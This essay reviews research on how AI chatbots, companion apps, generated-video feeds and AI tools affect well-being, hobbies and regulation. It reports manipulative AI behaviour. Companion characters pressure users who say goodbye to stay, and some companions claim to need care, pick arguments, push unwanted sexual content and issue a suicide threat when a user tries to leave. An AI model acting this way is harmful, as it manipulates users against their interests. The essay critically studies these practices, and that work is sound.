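The best-known experiment on how chatbot use affects people's social lives is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person received $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with more expressive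 speech. They also assigned each person to choose their own topics, answer a daily personal question, or discuss a daily impersonal one.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. The average was 4.4 minutes for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. A few people averaged much more, up to almost 28 minutes a day.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users who had started at the same level. These differences were small. Participants also chose how long to use ChatGPT, so something else, such as a quarrel with a friend,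 may have made some of them both lonelier and more likely to use it.

After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage faded among heavier users. The type of voice affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time undoes some of the benefit of random assignment and weakens the comparison.

Most participants (71.5 percent) had never used a companion chatbot, so the results apply better to ordinary users with a small daily task than to people who spend whole evenings talking to an AI character.

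### Companion chatbots

Companion apps let people talk to a character, such as a friend, partner or fictional hero. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. It also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly, though that survey probably included general assistants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. People who used AI this way mostly used assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

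These apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and all three bring in more when users stay for years and visit often. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT.

Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted visits to five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). They signed up, bought a subscription, canceled it, and noted what messages the apps sent after 4 and 25 hours of inactivity. All five used dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the researcher opened a chat and suggested similar characters whenever the chat closed. Linky had daily tasks, levels and slot-machine games. Mobile games use similar techniques. The researchers did not measure how much longer these techniques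 kept people in the apps.

### When users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a technique that mobile games could hardly use, because it depends on users signaling that they are about to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In three sets of chat records, they did so in 12 to 23 percent of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

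De Freitas and colleagues tested how apps respond to a goodbye by having an AI model play the user. It exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share that did was 59 percent in PolyBuzz, 57 percent in Talkie, 31 percent in Replika, 27 percent in Character.ai and 14 percent in Chai. None did in Flourish, a mental well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37 percent leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31 percent.

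The audit doesn't show that anyone designed these replies. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many clingy goodbyes, and users wrote many of the characters. But Flourish's record suggests that a company can prevent such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

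| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| A plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

The most effective reply multiplied the number of messages by about 16 but added less than a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and there was no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. In 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to go. Many were also polite to the software, as they would be to a person on the phone.

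In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. This fits the theory that users pushed too far eventually quit, and it gives companies a reason to drop the worst replies. But needy and coercive replies hurt the companies most. Hinting at one more thing to say, which kept people longest, drew a negative response in only 4 percent of the conversations that continued, so competition for users is unlikely to eliminate that tactic.

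In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked for similar behavior in real relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The excerpts included messages in which the companion claimed to need the user's care, picked arguments or pushed unwanted sexual content. One app generated a suicide threat when a user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found some participants through their public posts about AI relationships, so the group may overrepresent people with strong stories to tell.

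Users are often happy with these relationships. In the interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most participants thought an AI partner had been good for them overall. One said the companion's reminders helped her take her medication. Another counted it as a benefit that he had stopped taking medication and left therapy.

### A month and a year with a companion

Kirk and colleagues tested whether warmer chatbots are better company. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through jokes, personal remarks and expressions of interest. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

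At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people became more attached to the warm versions over the month, and their sadness when conversations ended grew faster than it did with the cold ones. Four weeks of conversations did not noticeably improve people's mental or social health.

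Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and some people may be sad to end any daily routine. The conversations were also scheduled, so the trial can't show how long people would have talked by choice. Still, because the appeal faded, a company that asks people which of two replies they prefer will tend to pick a warmer chatbot than they would want after a month. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, with scores rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

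Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 had stopped using the app. People who had used it most intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to confide in it more. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

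Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots replacing human company. But they measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same second survey, so loneliness could equally have driven people to chatbots. App use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The estimated harm through lost human contact is also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of use.

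The effect of an hour with an AI companion depends on what it replaces. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked with a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it. They also felt less lonely than a comparison group on four of the seven days, although loneliness fell over the week in that group too. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. It also describes a study in which texting another person every day worked better than texting a chatbot, although the pairs of people had briefly met first. An evening with a companion may leave someone slightly better off than an evening of videos, but probably worse off than an evening with a friend.

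### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making such videos and watching other people's. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and regularly tells investors how much time people spend on its apps. In October 2025 it reported that time spent watching video on Instagram had risen by more than 30 percent in a year. OpenAI said it did not optimize Sora's feed for time spent and had designed the app to encourage making videos over watching them. In March 2026 it announced that it was closing the app.

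Sora's closure suggests that a feed of AI-generated videos is not automatically a good business. Generating video takes far more computing power than generating text, and Sora competed with apps whose users supply videos for free. The economics are better for a company that already has a large audience and can show each generated clip to many people.

Time spent watching AI-generated video is hard to measure because the clips also circulate on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, where people watch them among ordinary videos and may not notice the difference. A time diary would record both kinds as watching videos, and a phone's log would show only the app. How a clip was made matters less for leisure than the ranking software, which can promote generated and filmed clips in the same way.

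### Tools for making and learning

Creative and educational tools mostly charge subscriptions, so their makers need customers who keep using them. Duolingo, the largest language-learning app, also shows ads to people who don't pay. The company steers largely by its number of daily users, which passed 50 million in 2025. OpenAI watches the same measure, but it may suit language learning better than conversation, since short daily practice is a good way to learn vocabulary. Duolingo also counts the days in a row each person has practiced, and some people will do the easiest lesson just before midnight to keep their count.

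AI has also made some creative hobbies much easier to start. In October 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) described a turning point in making computer games by telling an AI model what to build. A few years ago, a teenager with an idea for a game needed months of programming lessons before anything moved on the screen. Now they can have a first playable version on the first evening. This removes part of the dull early stage when most beginners give up, as they do in amateur astronomy.

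There is much less evidence on whether AI keeps beginners going. Most of the research concerns schoolwork and measures learning over weeks, not whether people continue for years. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students in a Harvard physics course learned more in less time, and felt more motivated, with a carefully designed AI tutor than in class.

The design of an AI tutor can strongly affect how much people learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey either a standard chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI while they practiced mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, practice scores were 48 percent higher with the standard chatbot and 127 percent higher with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without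 AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same. A beginner who uses AI to skip the difficult parts of a hobby may likewise make impressive things early but learn little.

If a chatbot answers beginners' questions about a hobby well, fewer of them may have a reason to join a club, and clubs supply many of the rewards that keep people involved for decades.

### Rebuilding old games

Decompilation shows what can happen when AI becomes good at a hobby. Hobbyists take a video game that is available only as a machine-readable program and write source code that reproduces the program exactly. They do it to move old games to new devices, modify them, find tricks for finishing them faster, preserve them, or for the challenge. A moderately large game used to take several volunteers years. The site decomp.dev hosted tools and showed how much of each game volunteers had decompiled.

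*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had broken "the community aspect" of the work. Hobbyists aim for an exact match, which suits AI because a computer can check it automatically. Encounter accepted that AI could speed up the work if people guided it and reviewed the code. But outsiders were copying half-finished projects, having AI complete them and releasing poor versions before the original volunteers could finish. Encounter had added the progress figures to make slow work more fun, since each fraction of a percent took effort, but people with AI subscriptions had turned them into "a hollow numbers game."

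Kicevski (2026) reports in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* that decomp.dev stopped listing projects publicly and accepting new ones, but still tracks existing projects on their own pages. According to McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, some other decompilation communities have given up altogether.

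People who wanted to play an old game on a new computer have gained from this. The volunteers who enjoyed the work have lost the most, though we can't tell from one administrator's account how many have stopped. Some may have moved to private groups or harder games.

### Which of Stebbins's qualities survive

Of Stebbins's six qualities of serious leisure, perseverance and the use of special skill depend most on a person's own effort, so AI can undermine them most. If a model can rebuild a game while its user sleeps, the user doesn't need to persevere. A hobbyist can still develop skill in directing the model and checking its work, as Encounter's remarks about guidance and review suggest. But this skill resembles managing a project more than solving a puzzle, and people who took up the hobby for the puzzles may not want it.

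People who build on what AI produces may still have a career in a hobby, with its stages of achievement. Someone who makes a first game in an evening can go on to make better ones and learn about level design, music and what players enjoy. Decompilation had a fixed goal, so once AI could reach it, hobbyists had little left to progress toward. AI is probably less of a threat to hobbies with open-ended goals.

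Of the lasting benefits of making something, the object is the easiest to keep when AI does the work, since a generated portrait can hang on a wall like a painted one. The sense of accomplishment is harder to preserve, and so is the identity that goes with it, because "I am a painter" means something to other people only if painting is difficult.

The social side of decomp.dev failed first. Volunteers had relied on one another's different skills, and the public progress figures had shown who was contributing. AI removed that reliance and made honest effort impossible to tell from automated work, so newcomers could no longer earn respect in the old way.

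Chess is an encouraging counterexample. Computers have outplayed the best humans since the mid-2000s, but millions of people still play, study and join clubs. Chess players compete against each other, and their rules forbid help from a computer during a game. Choirs, team sports and climbing are similarly protected because people do them for the activity itself rather than for a product such as a recording. The hobbies most at risk are those whose members stayed together to make something that other people wanted and that AI can now supply.

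### Rules in California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. Companies must make clear that the companion is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. An earlier draft also banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, the principle behind slot machines, but legislators removed that ban.

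Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or prioritize engagement over its safety limits. Technology trade groups campaigned against the bill, and Newsom agreed that its broad wording could end up banning minors from using such products. Another California law, passed in 2024, restricts addictive feeds for minors without a parent's consent. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, sued, arguing that choosing what appears in a feed is protected speech, but a federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025.

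Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to let people know when they are talking to a machine. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to users' well-being. In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had broken this act through features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. TikTok rejected the findings as false.

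The Commission has also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act that would cover addictive design. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions.

The companies' objections have some merit. A ban on AI companions for teenagers would deprive the teenagers who benefit from them, and age checks require everyone to hand over personal information. Australia's experience also suggests that many teenagers would get around a ban.

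But current rules require little of the companies. OpenAI introduced break reminders voluntarily. A reminder every three hours would not have reached even the heaviest user in the MIT trial. The European ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is likely, which would be hard to show for a message that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half. The Digital Services Act mainly covers platforms that publish their users' content, so it may not cover private chats with a companion.

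Chen and Hiniker describe how the US Federal Trade Commission acted against a similar technique at Match Group, which had sold dating subscriptions by notifying people that someone was interested in them. The commission's order restricted deceptive advertising and made subscriptions easier to cancel. A similar rule for companion apps could ban emotional appeals after a user says goodbye, and regulators could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit.
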